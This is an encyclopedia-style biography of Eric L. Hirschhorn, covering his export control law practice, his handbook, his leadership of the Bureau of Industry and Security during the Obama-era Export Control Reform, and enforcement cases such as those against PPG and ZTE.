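# Eric L. Hirschhorn: export control lawyer, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, and commentator

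## Training, private practice and the export control handbook, 1968–2010

Eric L. Hirschhorn is an American lawyer who has spent most of his career on export controls, the United States government's rules on which goods, software and technology may go abroad, and to whom. From April 2010 to January 2017 he ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of sensitive commercial technology. He had held a more junior export control post at Commerce in 1980 and 1981. Between the two jobs he advised companies on how to obey the rules, argued on industry's behalf for loosening them, and wrote a handbook on them that is now in its fourth edition.

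His record therefore lets readers compare what he asked for as a lawyer for exporters with what he did once he had the power to decide. Export controls are still contested. In April 2026 the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed 15 export control bills ahead of a House committee vote, arguing that American chips should not power AI systems that support China's military and security services. Hirschhorn's views still circulate in that debate. He testified before the U.S. Senate (2019) two years after he left office, and in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Assistant Secretary Kendler*, Kendler, a later Commerce official, borrowed his line that controls the United States imposes alone are like "damming half the river".

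### How the controls work

Five departments and agencies administer US export controls and sanctions, according to the publisher's description of the handbook's current edition, by Hirschhorn, Egan and Krauland. The Commerce Department controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and lower-level military items. The State Department controls the more sensitive military items, listed on the US Munitions List. The Treasury runs about thirty economic sanctions programmes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls nuclear-related commodities, and the Energy Department restricts American assistance to foreign nuclear programmes.

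State Department officials have a simpler task than Commerce officials in one respect, because they know that the item they are reviewing has a military purpose, while Commerce officials usually have to find out what the purpose is. At his confirmation hearing in November 2009, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Nominations of: Eric L. Hirschhorn, Marisa Lago, and Steven L. Jacques* (2010), Hirschhorn took up a senator's example of fertilizer, which a farmer can spread on a field or an insurgent can use to make a bomb.

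An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which describes items by technical parameters under numbered entries. Entry 8C001, which Virginia Tech reproduced in comments collected in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Record of Comments* (2008), is typical. It covers syntactic foam, a material made of hollow plastic or glass spheres set in resin, if the foam is for marine depths of more than 1,000 metres and has a density below 561 kilograms per cubic metre. The entry also gives the reasons for control, here national security and antiterrorism, and each reason corresponds to a column in a chart of countries. The exporter looks up the destination in that chart, so the same foam may need a licence for one country but not another.

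Some entries also carried exceptions. Exporters could ship up to $3,000 worth of certain very quiet water tunnels, which engineers use to measure the noise of propulsion models, to eligible countries without applying for a licence. The foam had no such exception. Life jackets, wetsuits and dive computers were at the bottom of the same category, controlled only on antiterrorism grounds. Virginia Tech's reviewer was baffled to find life vests there, since anyone could buy them overseas.

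That complaint concerns one of the factors officials weigh when they draw up the list. In an interview after he left office, FreightWaves' *Talking Trade with former BIS chief Eric Hirschhorn*, he explained that they begin with how sophisticated a technology is and how useful it would be to a military, then consider its civilian uses and whether buyers can get it from other countries.

Decisions on individual licences, by contrast, mostly concern the customer. Officials ask whether the end user is reliable, the stated end use is credible, and the customer's home country can be trusted. The Commerce Department processes the application, with foreign policy advice from the State Department, military advice from the Defense Department, and information about the buyer from the intelligence agencies. It also consults the Energy Department. There is no formula for combining these answers. Hirschhorn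 told the senators that the decision was "a question principally of risk tolerance", because in a sense any sale involves a risk.

US-origin goods also stay under American jurisdiction when a foreign owner resells them, so a trader in Dubai may need a US licence to re-export an American component. Whether an item needs a licence can depend on its end use as well as its technical parameters. Epstein (2006), in *The China “Military Catch-All” Rule*, described a Commerce Department proposal to require licences for many more commercial products going to China, but only where the buyer would put them to a military use. He warned that the proposal would make exporters look more closely at what their customers did with the goods.

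An export can also occur without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer on its staff, the regulations treat this as an export to the engineer's home country, called a "deemed export". BIS determined the home country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it would treat an Iranian who became a permanent resident of Canada and then moved to the United States as a Canadian.

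### Route into the field

Hirschhorn's early jobs had nothing to do with exports. He took a bachelor's degree at the University of Chicago and a law degree at Columbia, where, according to the American Law Institute's *Eric L. Hirschhorn*, he was a Harlan Fiske Stone Scholar, an academic honour. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Eric Hirschhorn* lists his posts with dates, beginning in 1968 with a three-year fellowship at MFY Legal Services, a legal aid organisation.

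Hirschhorn went to work in 1971 for a group of Democrats in the New York State Assembly. One of them was Stephen Solarz, later a congressman, who described the job when he introduced Hirschhorn to the senators in 2009. In 1971 Solarz was a back-bencher, and he joked that he had so little influence that he received licence plate number 152 in a chamber of 150 members. He and a few other back-benchers had "the quaint notion" that they ought to understand the bills they voted on, so they pooled their staff money and hired Hirschhorn to brief them every Monday morning on the week's calendar.

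He moved from Albany to Washington, where he worked as legislative assistant to Bella Abzug, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, from 1971 to 1973. He next spent two years at the law firm Cadwalader, Wickersham & Taft, and then two more as chief counsel to a House subcommittee on government information and individual rights.

Hirschhorn came to export controls by accident. His boss in the House ran for the Senate and lost, leaving him looking for work in late 1976. He had no connection with Jimmy Carter's campaign, but an acquaintance passed his résumé to the transition team, and he joined the new president's reorganisation staff, in the section for national security and international affairs. The National Academy of Public Administration lists the post as deputy associate director at the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that oversees the rest of the executive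 branch.

Two of his assignments there led to his later career. He worked on the 1979 reorganisation of trade functions, which gave Commerce the Foreign Commercial Service and the administration of anti-dumping duties, and got to know people at the department. He also represented the budget office when the agencies reviewed the bill that became the Export Administration Act of 1979, the statute behind Commerce's controls. He was involved because the bill contained organisational provisions.

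Commerce then hired him as deputy assistant secretary for export administration, a post he held for about a year and a half. BIS was not yet a separate bureau. Besides dual-use exports, he oversaw import restraints on national security grounds and the department's participation in the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. He also enforced the US embargo on sales of grain and other farm products to the Soviet Union, imposed after the invasion of Afghanistan. He later criticised unilateral controls of this kind on behalf of clients.

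Hirschhorn also oversaw the antiboycott rules, which restrict American companies from supporting the Arab League's boycott of Israel. He told the Senate in 2009 that he still took pride in having personally negotiated the first six-figure settlement under them.

### Private practice, 1981–2010

Carter's defeat ended the appointment, and in 1981 Hirschhorn joined a small international trade firm in Georgetown. He became a partner in 1983 and stayed with Winston & Strawn and its predecessor firms until 2010.

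Much of Hirschhorn's export work was explaining to clients whether a sale needed the government's permission in advance. If it did, he helped prepare the application. He also helped companies with their internal compliance programmes and represented some of them when the government suspected a violation. He told FreightWaves that in close cases, clients nearly always asked whether the government would go after individuals if things went wrong. He remembered that question when he later had enforcement agents working for him.

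Hirschhorn's job changed as the Soviet Union fell. Until about 1990, the controls were mainly meant to keep militarily useful technology from Moscow, and an exporter could tell fairly easily which customers would worry the government. Afterwards the government also worried about other states and non-state groups, so more of the work was finding out who the customer really was.

Besides practicing export law, Hirschhorn litigated a good deal, often on railroad matters, and advised his firm on ethics. At different times he chaired the District of Columbia Bar's legal ethics committee and its committee on the rules of professional conduct.

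Hirschhorn's firm brought a lawsuit that later came up in the Senate. It challenged an Illinois law that added a state embargo on Sudan to the federal one over the atrocities in Darfur. The firm represented the National Foreign Trade Council (a business group), eight Illinois police and fire pension funds, and nine retirees. The federal district court in Chicago agreed that federal law pre-empted the Illinois statute, and the state repealed it and passed a substitute instead of appealing.

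Senator Richard Shelby, the senior Republican on the Banking Committee, later described the suit as an effort to stop Illinois from divesting. Hirschhorn answered that he had never opposed letting public pension funds sell their holdings in companies that dealt with Sudan or Iran, and that his clients had objected to a state running a foreign policy that conflicted with the federal government's. The suit overturned a law aimed at Sudan, so Shelby had a point about its effect. But the ruling concerned who may impose an embargo, so it is poor evidence of Hirschhorn's views on Sudan.

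### The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer

His most visible work for industry was with the Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer (ICOTT), a group of eight trade associations formed to deal with Commerce and State on export controls. The group relied on volunteers at first. By Hirschhorn's account, it decided in 1986 to hire staff and chose him as executive secretary, a job he did as part of his law practice. In that role he testified before Congress and signed comments on proposed rules. The government listened to the group, and Mario Mancuso, who headed BIS under President George W. Bush, spoke at one of its meetings.

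The statute that Hirschhorn had helped to review in 1979 lapsed in 1994, after which presidents kept its provisions in force by executive order (Senate Banking Committee, 1999). Congress revived it briefly, but it expired again in 2001. Wolf (2018), a former Commerce official who testified to the House on a replacement, explained that the regulations had since depended on an emergency powers law and an annual presidential notice.

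In June 1999 Hirschhorn testified for ICOTT, alongside executives from Intel and Nortel, before the Senate committee that was trying to write a new act. According to the Congressional Information Service's *Review of the Export Control Authorities* (1999), the panel complained mainly about the thresholds above which a computer needed a licence. The draft bill would have required the relevant departments to agree before Commerce approved an application, in effect giving each a veto.

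Shelby and his colleague Jim Bunning read Hirschhorn's statements to the committee back to him ten years later. He had told the committee that "unilateral controls don't work" and that the United States should not restrict trade more than other countries did. He had also suggested giving Commerce more authority over dual-use exports and Defense and State less. In 1999 he had urged the committee to consider "terminating (or greatly limiting)" the reach of American controls beyond American territory. He objected that US-origin goods remained subject to control for ever, however many times they changed hands. He also cited the Iran-Libya Sanctions Act of 1996, which penalised foreign firms for investing in Iran's energy sector, and called it a secondary boycott.

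ICOTT was still making the same argument in November 2006, when Commerce invited comments on its foreign policy controls, which serve diplomatic aims such as opposing terrorism. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the comments, the coalition considered these controls largely ineffective because the United States imposed them alone. ICOTT wanted the government to keep a unilateral control only where its symbolic value justified the harm to American workers and businesses, and to let it lapse if allies would not join in. It also asked that companies be free to supply one-for-one emergency replacement parts for commercial aircraft in sanctioned countries.

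Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, argued in the same round of comments that the American antiterrorism controls caught mass-market machines that buyers could get anywhere. It pointed out that the controls applied to computers with a processing speed of 0.00001 weighted teraflops or more. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty countries agree on controls for arms and dual-use items, had just raised its threshold to 0.75 weighted teraflops, which was 75,000 times higher.

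The case against re-export controls is harder to make. Shelby cited Mayrow General Trading, a Dubai company that had diverted American goods to Iran, some of which ended up in roadside bombs used against US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Shelby argued that the government could not have acted against such a firm if American jurisdiction had ended at the first sale.

Hirschhorn replied, without defending the old position, that a lawyer in private practice argues his clients' case and does not see the intelligence and military assessments on which officials rely. This is a fair account of a lawyer's duty, and a reason not to treat every ICOTT submission as his own view. But he may also have conceded more than he meant to, because ICOTT had been telling the government that unilateral controls did not work, and its chief spokesman was now saying that he had not been able to see much of the evidence.

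The coalition also worked on narrower rules. In December 2006 it filed nine pages on the China military end-use proposal, signed by Hirschhorn's deputy, Edward Gerwin. In September 2008 Hirschhorn signed a six-page letter on deemed exports. An advisory committee had recommended that BIS apply the deemed export rule to fewer technologies but examine the people involved much more closely, considering their country of birth, earlier residences and past activities as well as their latest passport.

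In a letter in the same file, Qualcomm, a large employer of foreign engineers, welcomed the shorter list but rejected the wider inquiry into nationality that came with it. It pointed out that America's partners did not control deemed exports, so a foreign competitor could hire the same engineer for the same work without waiting for a licence. It opposed the inquiry partly because EU privacy and employment law forbade employers to ask such questions.

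Two months later Hirschhorn signed a shorter ICOTT letter on a plan to spare companies some licences for internal transfers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Record of Public Comments* (2008) explains that a parent company and the subsidiaries it controlled could have transferred many listed items among themselves. In return, they would have needed the bureau's approval for a detailed control plan and would have had to file annual reports and accept audits. AeA, an electronics trade association, liked the idea but thought the conditions spoiled it, and concluded that the plan added little to the existing system.

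### The handbook

Hirschhorn also set down the rules for other practitioners in *The Export Control and Embargo Handbook* (1999), a 518-page book from Oceana Publications, a legal publisher in New York State. The second edition (2004) is listed in Oxford University Press's catalogue, and the third came out early in 2010, within months of his taking charge of BIS. The fourth appeared early in 2022 under a new title, *U.S. Export Controls and Economic Sanctions*, with two co-authors from the law firm Steptoe & Johnson. Brian Egan had been the State Department's legal adviser and, before that, a Treasury lawyer. Edward Krauland had once worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

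Hirschhorn and colleagues arrange the book by agency. The first chapter covers Commerce's controls, the second State's, the third economic sanctions, and the fourth nuclear exports and assistance to foreign nuclear activities, with a glossary and a table of cases at the back. This arrangement suits exporters, who have to work out which department has jurisdiction before they can use the detailed rules. The Commerce chapter now includes lower-level military goods, many of which moved from State's list during Hirschhorn's time at BIS.

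The publisher calls the book a user's manual rather than an academic or historical treatise, and a "must" for anyone who deals with these regulations. The FreightWaves interviewer said many regard it as the de facto book on the subject. Neither the publisher nor the friendly interviewer is a disinterested judge, but four editions in 23 years suggest steady demand.

When he spoke to FreightWaves, Hirschhorn was still working on the fourth edition, which he wanted to go beyond what he called the "fairly straightforward review" of the regulations in the third. He planned to tell readers why a given rule existed, what a licensing officer would wonder about their application, and what an enforcement agent would wonder about their conduct.

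## Nomination and the reform of export controls, 2009–2017

President Obama announced on 11 September 2009 that he intended to nominate Hirschhorn to run BIS. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, in *Obama to Nominate Hirschhorn to BIS Under Secretary* (2009), reported that the choice had surprised pundits. Hirschhorn's name had come up early, but he had repeatedly told colleagues that he did not want the job. Obama had ordered a review of the export control system a month before, and Commerce Secretary Gary Locke said he looked forward to Hirschhorn's help in carrying out the reform.

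### The confirmation hearing

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Hirschhorn and two nominees to other departments on 5 November, in a hearing that lasted about an hour. Senator Shelby asked how someone who had told Congress that unilateral controls did not work could enforce them. Hirschhorn answered that such controls had drawbacks but were often important, and that he would have no trouble enforcing the law as it stood.

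Shelby also asked whether he still wanted to give Commerce more say over dual-use exports and the State and Defense Departments less. Hirschhorn praised the existing "team approach" to licensing and did not say whether he had changed his mind. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, in *Hirschhorn Tells Confirmation Hearing What It Wants to Hear* (2009), judged that he had side-stepped the question.

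Much of the reform Hirschhorn led at Commerce consisted of moving items from State's control to Commerce's. After he left office, he told FreightWaves that the Bureau of Industry and Security could take over the rest of the Munitions List, at least for commercial sales, with State, Defense and the intelligence agencies still advising.

Shelby and Senator Bunning sent Hirschhorn follow-up questions in writing. In most of his answers, he promised to enforce the law regardless of what he had argued for clients, and he told Bunning that this included the rule requiring foreign companies to get American permission to re-export American technology. When Bunning asked whether he would post more than the five agents then working abroad on diversion to Iran, Hirschhorn would not commit before consulting the bureau's enforcement staff.

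Shelby anticipated a central problem of the reform in one of his written questions. Locke had recently proposed to drop licence requirements for dual-use exports to many allied countries. Shelby asked how the United States would keep goods from reaching Iran if exporters could send them to, for example, the European Union without a licence. Hirschhorn replied that he had not worked on the proposal, but agreed with Locke that it would need strong protections against re-export, which Hirschhorn himself had to supply in 2011.

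### Appointment and confirmation

The nomination then stalled. In February 2010 Shelby reportedly used holds to delay Senate votes on dozens of nominees because of a dispute over Air Force refuelling tankers. The Washington Times (2010) reported in March that he had lifted most of the holds but that the Senate had still not acted on Hirschhorn.

The newspaper also looked at his recent clients. One was a US unit of the shipping company DHL, which in 2009 settled a federal case over its deliveries to Iran, Sudan and Syria for $9.4 million. Two others were Hong Kong companies on BIS's Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom certain exports require a licence. BIS had listed them for suspected ties to Mayrow General Trading, the Dubai company that Shelby cited in his written questions.

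Administration officials said Hirschhorn had begun representing the two Hong Kong companies only after BIS listed them. Christopher Wall, a former assistant secretary at Commerce, thought the work counted in Hirschhorn's favour, because a company gets off the list by showing that it complies with the rules and needs a lawyer's advice to do so. The department said Hirschhorn would stay out of matters involving his former clients for two years.

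Obama then appointed Hirschhorn without Senate confirmation, using the president's constitutional power to fill vacancies while the Senate is in recess. Such an appointment lapses at the end of the Senate's next session. Obama announced his choice on Saturday 27 March 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Eric Hirschhorn Takes Lead at Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2010), and Hirschhorn took the oath on 2 April.

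The president still wanted a confirmed official, and he resubmitted Hirschhorn's nomination on 21 April 2010, according to a U.S. Senate list of nominations. The Senate did not confirm him that year, so Obama nominated him again in the new Congress. A U.S. Senate calendar shows that the Banking Committee reported the new nomination on 14 April 2011. Kulisch noted in *Washington Notebook* that the committee's vote was unanimous. The full Senate confirmed Hirschhorn on 31 October 2011, according to the Congressional Record (2011), although Kulisch gave the date as 1 November. His temporary appointment had about two months left. He stayed in office until 20 January 2017.

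Accounts of his career give two titles for the same post. The Senate confirmed him as Under Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, a title that matched the bureau's earlier name, the Bureau of Export Administration. In office he used the title Under Secretary for Industry and Security, as does his official profile, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Eric L. Hirschhorn, Under Secretary for Industry and Security* (2014). President Trump used the old title for his first nominee to the post in 2017, but by 2025 the Senate was voting under the new one, as Congress.wiki shows.

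### The problem and the plan

Export Control Reform was under way before Hirschhorn arrived. Representative Howard Berman recalled in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Export Controls, Arms Sales, and Reform* (2011) that Defense Secretary Robert Gates and National Security Adviser James Jones had urged Obama to pursue it in July 2009. That August, Obama ordered the National Security Council to study the system, and an interagency task force drew up a plan.

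Their main complaint concerned the Munitions List, which relied heavily on what the designer had intended, whereas the Commerce Control List mostly uses technical parameters. An item fell under the Munitions List if anyone had "specifically designed, modified, adapted, or configured" it for a military use, however trivial the item was. Hirschhorn's example in *Remarks of Eric L. Hirschhorn* (2010) was brake pads for military vehicles.

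State therefore reviewed the export of a fighter's bolts and screws with the same care as the export of the fighter. Gates said that the system spent 95 percent of its time and energy on easy cases. American re-export controls also applied to any foreign product that contained an American part from the Munitions List, whatever the part was worth. Exporters called this the "see-through" rule. Foreign manufacturers could avoid it by designing American parts out of their products, which reduced American suppliers' sales without improving security.

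The administration responded in 2010 by proposing a single control list, a single licensing agency, a single agency to coordinate enforcement and a single computer system. Liang (2011), in *House Takes Up Export Reform Debate*, reported that officials called these the four "singularities". The computer system was needed because the four departments that reviewed a Commerce licence application used different systems and had access to different data.

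In August 2010 Hirschhorn told exporters that the administration was preparing a bill to create the licensing agency. The agency would take over licensing and civil enforcement from BIS, the State Department office that licenses arms exports, and the Treasury office that runs sanctions. Hirschhorn had taken charge of BIS a few months earlier, and the plan would have ended it as a separate bureau and moved its criminal investigators to Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

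### Rewriting the lists

The agencies could start revising the lists without a new law. The Defense Department led a category-by-category review of the Munitions List to turn it into what officials called a "positive list", which names the items it covers and describes them by objective criteria. The review began with tanks and military vehicles, for which State proposed new text in December 2010. Naval vessels and aircraft were to follow. Items left out of the new text would move to the Commerce Control List after the congressional notification that the Arms Export Control Act requires.

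In July 2011 BIS proposed adding a new group of entries, the "600 series", to its own list for less important military items. In *Under Secretary Eric L. Hirschhorn Update 2011 Remarks*, Hirschhorn called the proposal the vessel into which the agencies would pour what came off the Munitions List.

No list can name every part of every weapon, so the rules also needed a general test for parts. The 2011 proposal contained a single definition of "specially designed", a term the administration wanted to mean the same thing across the regulations. The definition BIS adopted in 2013 first covers any part made for use with a controlled item, then excludes several groups of parts, including ordinary fasteners such as screws and rivets, and parts equivalent to ones already used in uncontrolled products. An exporter can settle many cases from facts about the part, without asking what its designer intended.

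The administration also planned to sort both lists into three tiers:

| Tier | Military or intelligence advantage | Availability | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | Critical | Almost only from the United States | Licence for every destination |
| Middle | Substantial | From the countries that coordinate their controls with the United States | No licence for close allies, with safeguards |
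| Lowest | Significant | More widely available | Further exemptions, and possible removal from the list |

Items would move down as the technology spread. Hirschhorn told the House in prepared testimony, *Statement of Eric L. Hirschhorn* (2011), that the old system had long failed to take items off the lists when they no longer needed control. Once both lists had the same structure, officials could merge them.

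He offered a new rule on encryption products as early proof that lighter controls could also serve security. BIS had cut by 70 percent the number of transactions that needed a technical review before export. In exchange, companies had to register and report each year on their products, which gave the Defense Department more complete information.

### The exception for allies

Locke's idea of licence-free trade with allies became a regulation on 16 June 2011, under the name License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization. It covered exports of almost everything on the Commerce Control List to 36 countries: most of Europe, plus Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Argentina. It also covered a narrower range of items for eight other places, including India, Israel, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Hirschhorn estimated that the exception could remove the need for 3,000 of the 22,000 licences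 that BIS had issued the year before.

The safeguards answered the question Shelby had asked in 2009. An exporter who used the exception had to tell the buyer about the restrictions on the goods, and the buyer had to promise in writing, before shipment, not to send them outside the permitted countries without American authorisation. Hirschhorn told the House that this statement would give prosecutors a new "enforcement hook".

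On behalf of ICOTT, Hirschhorn had argued against re-export controls, but the exception depended on them. It lifted the licence requirement from the first sale and controlled later ones more tightly. He noted that this departed from the usual pattern, in which the first export often needed a licence and the re-export did not.

### An aircraft part before and after

Before the reform, a small metal bracket that fit only the F-18 fighter was on the Munitions List because its maker had designed it for a military aircraft. An American firm that made the bracket had to register with the State Department, even if military parts were a small share of its business. To sell the bracket to an Australian company, it needed a separate licence for each purchase order. If the Australian company built the bracket into its own product, that product also came under American re-export control. If the two firms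 wanted to make the bracket together, the State Department had to approve their agreement, and even a minor amendment required another filing and wait.

After the reform, the bracket falls under Commerce's 600 series. The firm no longer has to register with State because of the bracket. It can ship without a licence if the sale meets the exception's conditions for military parts and the Australian buyer has signed the statement on re-exports. The bracket is still controlled, and BIS applies a policy of denial if a Chinese company orders it.

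The State Department had nearly always approved sales of this kind to close allies. Hirschhorn told FreightWaves he thought this was why the State and Defense Departments accepted the change. The licences had taken up officials' time without stopping many sales.

### Who did the work

Hirschhorn gave Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary for export administration, most of the credit within Commerce for the reform. Wolf, who had been at BIS for several months when Hirschhorn arrived, sat in the interagency meetings day after day while officials went through the Munitions List. Hirschhorn said he was "very happy to have him do it". Wolf also explained the proposed 600 series in detail to exporters in July 2011 and contributed to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Export Control Reform* (2013), a hearing on what remained to be done.

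Hirschhorn also credited two White House officials, Mike Froman and Brian Nilsson, with keeping the departments at work. As a private lawyer, he had tried to interest the National Security Council in reform under presidents of both parties, but failed each time.

His own part was mainly political. He spent much of his first year explaining the plan to members of Congress and their staff, and he argued for it publicly in speeches and testimony. People had warned him that the Defense Department or Congress would block the reform. He decided not to "negotiate against" himself and to go ahead until he met an actual obstacle. By his account, he never met one he couldn't overcome. FreightWaves' *Hirschhorn replacement lined up* reported in 2017 that the administration and the export industry widely credited both him and Wolf with leading the reform at Commerce.

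### Objections in Congress

The plan for a single agency met resistance in Congress. At the House hearing in May 2011, Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that nobody had made a compelling case for restructuring the whole system or for "a costly and perhaps unaccountable new Federal bureaucracy". Berman, the senior Democrat, generally supported the reform but also had doubts about the agency.

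Ros-Lehtinen also objected to the list review. Her committee had to examine each item the administration wanted to take off the Munitions List, possibly hundreds or thousands of them. She said it could not do this until it knew how Commerce would treat the items afterwards. She also thought the pace was straining officials to their limit. She proposed a much smaller bill, limited to generic parts such as rivets, wire and bolts.

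Representative Ed Royce, a California Republican, agreed that the old system was broken but feared that the reform would leak technology to China. He called the Commerce and State Departments naive about Chinese intentions and warned that one key piece of technology could do serious damage if it slipped through.

Hirschhorn addressed some of this in his testimony. He said that items designed for military use would stay under BIS control unless all the agencies, including Defense, agreed to release them, and that BIS would apply a strong policy of denial to military items for countries under American arms restrictions. Two months later he said the government had no plans to relax its ban on sending Munitions List items to China or on sending dual-use items to the Chinese military.

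These assurances addressed direct sales to China better than diversion through a third country. When an exporter applies for a licence, officials can check the buyer before the goods leave. Under the exception, they rely on the buyer's written promise, which helps them prosecute afterwards but does not recover the goods. The administration accepted that risk for the 36 countries because it expected officials to spend the time saved on riskier cases. Whether that was a good decision depends on how often allied buyers broke their promises and whether BIS had enough staff to detect violations.

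Berman raised human rights concerns, urging more caution about arms sales to the Middle East after the Arab Spring, the uprisings that had begun there a few months earlier. He said that arms would not make governments more democratic. His concern went beyond the list review, since a faster licensing system does not help decide which governments should have weapons. In his testimony, Hirschhorn mentioned human rights only briefly, committing to keep controls on implements of torture.

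### Results

In May 2011 Hirschhorn told the House that he was optimistic about aligning the lists within 12 months if Congress helped. That July he told exporters that every category would be in final form well before the end of 2012. When he left in January 2017, the agencies had finished 18 of the 21 categories.

The delay mattered to exporters because, as Kulisch wrote, the old rules cost them overseas sales. Hirschhorn said the reform took so long because the work was complicated and the agencies wanted to get it right. They had to decide, item by item, what needed to stay under the State Department's tight control. His explanation is plausible, but the scale of the task was already known in 2011, when Ros-Lehtinen was warning that the agencies had taken on too much at once.

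The larger plan came out unevenly:

| Goal in 2010 | Position in January 2017 |
| --- | --- |
| Single control list | State and Commerce still had separate lists, though much clearer ones |
| Single licensing agency | Congress never created it |
| Single enforcement coordination agency | Obama had ordered a coordination centre in November 2010, but the agencies kept their own investigators |
| Single computer system | Still unfinished |

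As part of the plan, the administration had wanted to move BIS's criminal investigators to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Hirschhorn later told FreightWaves that ICE's export control investigators should move to BIS instead.

He also said, in round numbers, that BIS was issuing about 20,000 licences a year when he arrived and about 40,000 when he left, by which time it took about two weeks over each. The reform was supposed to reduce licensing, but BIS had taken over thousands of items that State used to license, so the Commerce total cannot show whether exporters needed fewer licences overall. The processing time is better evidence for his case, since BIS reached it while handling about twice as many licences, although its budget had also grown.

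The Trump administration kept the reform and went ahead with the last three categories, which covered firearms, larger guns and ammunition. Hirschhorn was pleased, and expected these categories to bring the bureau's total close to 50,000 licences a year. In March 2020 Commerce took over export controls on most of the commercial firearms and ammunition in them, while State kept the more military weapons. The government never merged the two systems, and in 2026 exporters still have to work out whether a product belongs on State's list or Commerce's.

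## Enforcement and advanced technology decisions at the bureau, 2010–2017

Because Export Control Reform let companies ship more goods to allies without a licence, BIS had to rely more on punishing violations afterwards. Hirschhorn had firm views on who should be punished.

### Penalties for companies and individuals

Hirschhorn told FreightWaves that BIS was looking for "compliance, not scalps". He thought most exporters were trying to follow complicated rules. In *Remarks of Eric L. Hirschhorn, Under Secretary for Industry and Security* (2010), he promised to keep penalties low, where appropriate, for companies that had a good internal compliance programme and could show that their error was unintentional. Companies would also get credit for reporting their own violations. He planned to be tougher on companies whose programmes were poor enough to show that the companies did not care about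 the rules, and on individuals who flouted them.

BIS had usually penalised only the company. Hirschhorn objected that companies act through people. If a salesman makes an illegal sale and BIS fines his employer, shareholders who had no part in the sale pay the fine, and the salesman keeps his commission. The salesman has much more reason to refuse if he could go to prison or lose the right to export.

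Hirschhorn told exporters that by July 2011 BIS was considering penalties against individuals whenever they had deliberately committed a violation. The Justice Department could prosecute them, and a wilful violation carried up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS could impose a civil fine of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. It could also deny export privileges, which bars a person from taking part in any export under its rules and can end a career in international sales.

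Officials used several of these sanctions in a case involving PPG Industries, an American paint maker. PPG's Shanghai subsidiary had sold high-performance coatings for a nuclear power plant in Pakistan whose owner was on the Entity List, and had routed them through a third party in China. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in December 2010, and it and PPG paid about $3.75 million in total. Xun Wang, the subsidiary's former managing director, pleaded guilty in November 2011 and received a year in prison and a $100,000 fine. BIS also imposed a civil penalty and denied Wang export privileges. The case fits Hirschhorn's policy but may not have resulted from it, since the sales took place before he joined BIS.

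Shareholders still bore the cost of some of the largest penalties. In 2013 BIS imposed a $50 million civil penalty, then its largest, on the oilfield services company Weatherford over exports to Iran, Syria and other countries.

BIS also rewrote its guidelines for setting penalties. It proposed the revision in *Published 2015* (2015) and completed it in June 2016. If a company reported a less serious violation itself, officials started from half the value of the transaction. For an egregious violation that the company had not disclosed, they could start from the legal maximum.

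Hirschhorn said only that he hoped his message to individuals had improved compliance. Its effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the illegal sales that people decided not to make.

### The ZTE case

The largest case of his tenure concerned ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and smartphones. According to ICE, the company shipped about $32 million worth of US-origin items to Iran between January 2010 and January 2016 without the necessary licences, sending some of them through a third company.

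BIS obtained two internal ZTE documents that described how to evade export controls, one of them titled "Proposal for Import and Export Control Risk Avoidance". Iran Watch's *Documents Pertaining to the Addition of ZTE Corporation and Related Entities* (2016) reproduces the bureau's summary of the plan, in which ZTE would set up and control a series of "detached" companies (shell or front companies) and use them to re-export controlled items to sanctioned countries.

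On 8 March 2016 BIS put ZTE and three affiliates on the Entity List and published the two documents. China's Ministry of Commerce protested the listing. Cooley's *US Restricts Exports and Reexports to Chinese Telecom Company ZTE* (2016) explained that suppliers now needed a licence to send ZTE anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and that BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. The law firm Akin Gump cited a Bloomberg report that ZTE relied on American suppliers for 43 percent of the inputs for its Chinese-made handsets and network equipment, and bought more than $450 million of American goods a quarter.

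A listing is not strictly a penalty. In written answers printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020), Hirschhorn placed it "fairly low on the totem pole" of measures against a foreign company, because it only creates a licence requirement. But banks and large companies screen their customers against the list, and many refuse to deal with anyone on it. He said the usual purpose was to get a company to "clean up its act", and that a listed company would have little reason to cooperate if it could not get off the list.

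The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its restrictions on ZTE within 16 days of imposing them. Its *Temporary General License* (2016) restored the earlier rules for ZTE and one affiliate from 24 March to 30 June, but left two other affiliates restricted. ZTE had asked BIS to remove or change its listing and had made binding commitments to the government. BIS could renew the licence if it judged that ZTE was keeping those commitments, so ZTE could go on buying parts but had a reason to comply before each new deadline, every few months. The Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty* reported that the cutoff had prompted ZTE to come forward and negotiate.

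Hirschhorn left office on 20 January 2017, before the case was settled. BIS, under the new administration, extended the licence once more, to 29 March, as Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security February 24, 2017* (2017) records. On 7 March ZTE agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to export illegally, obstructing justice and making a false statement. The Justice Department's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million* put the combined penalty at $1.19 billion, which the law firm Wiley, in *ZTE Agrees to Pay up to $1.19 Billion for Violating U.S. Sanctions* (2017), called record-breaking:

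| Department | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Justice | $430.5 million in fines and forfeiture |
| Treasury | $100.9 million |
| Commerce (BIS) | $361 million, plus $300 million suspended |

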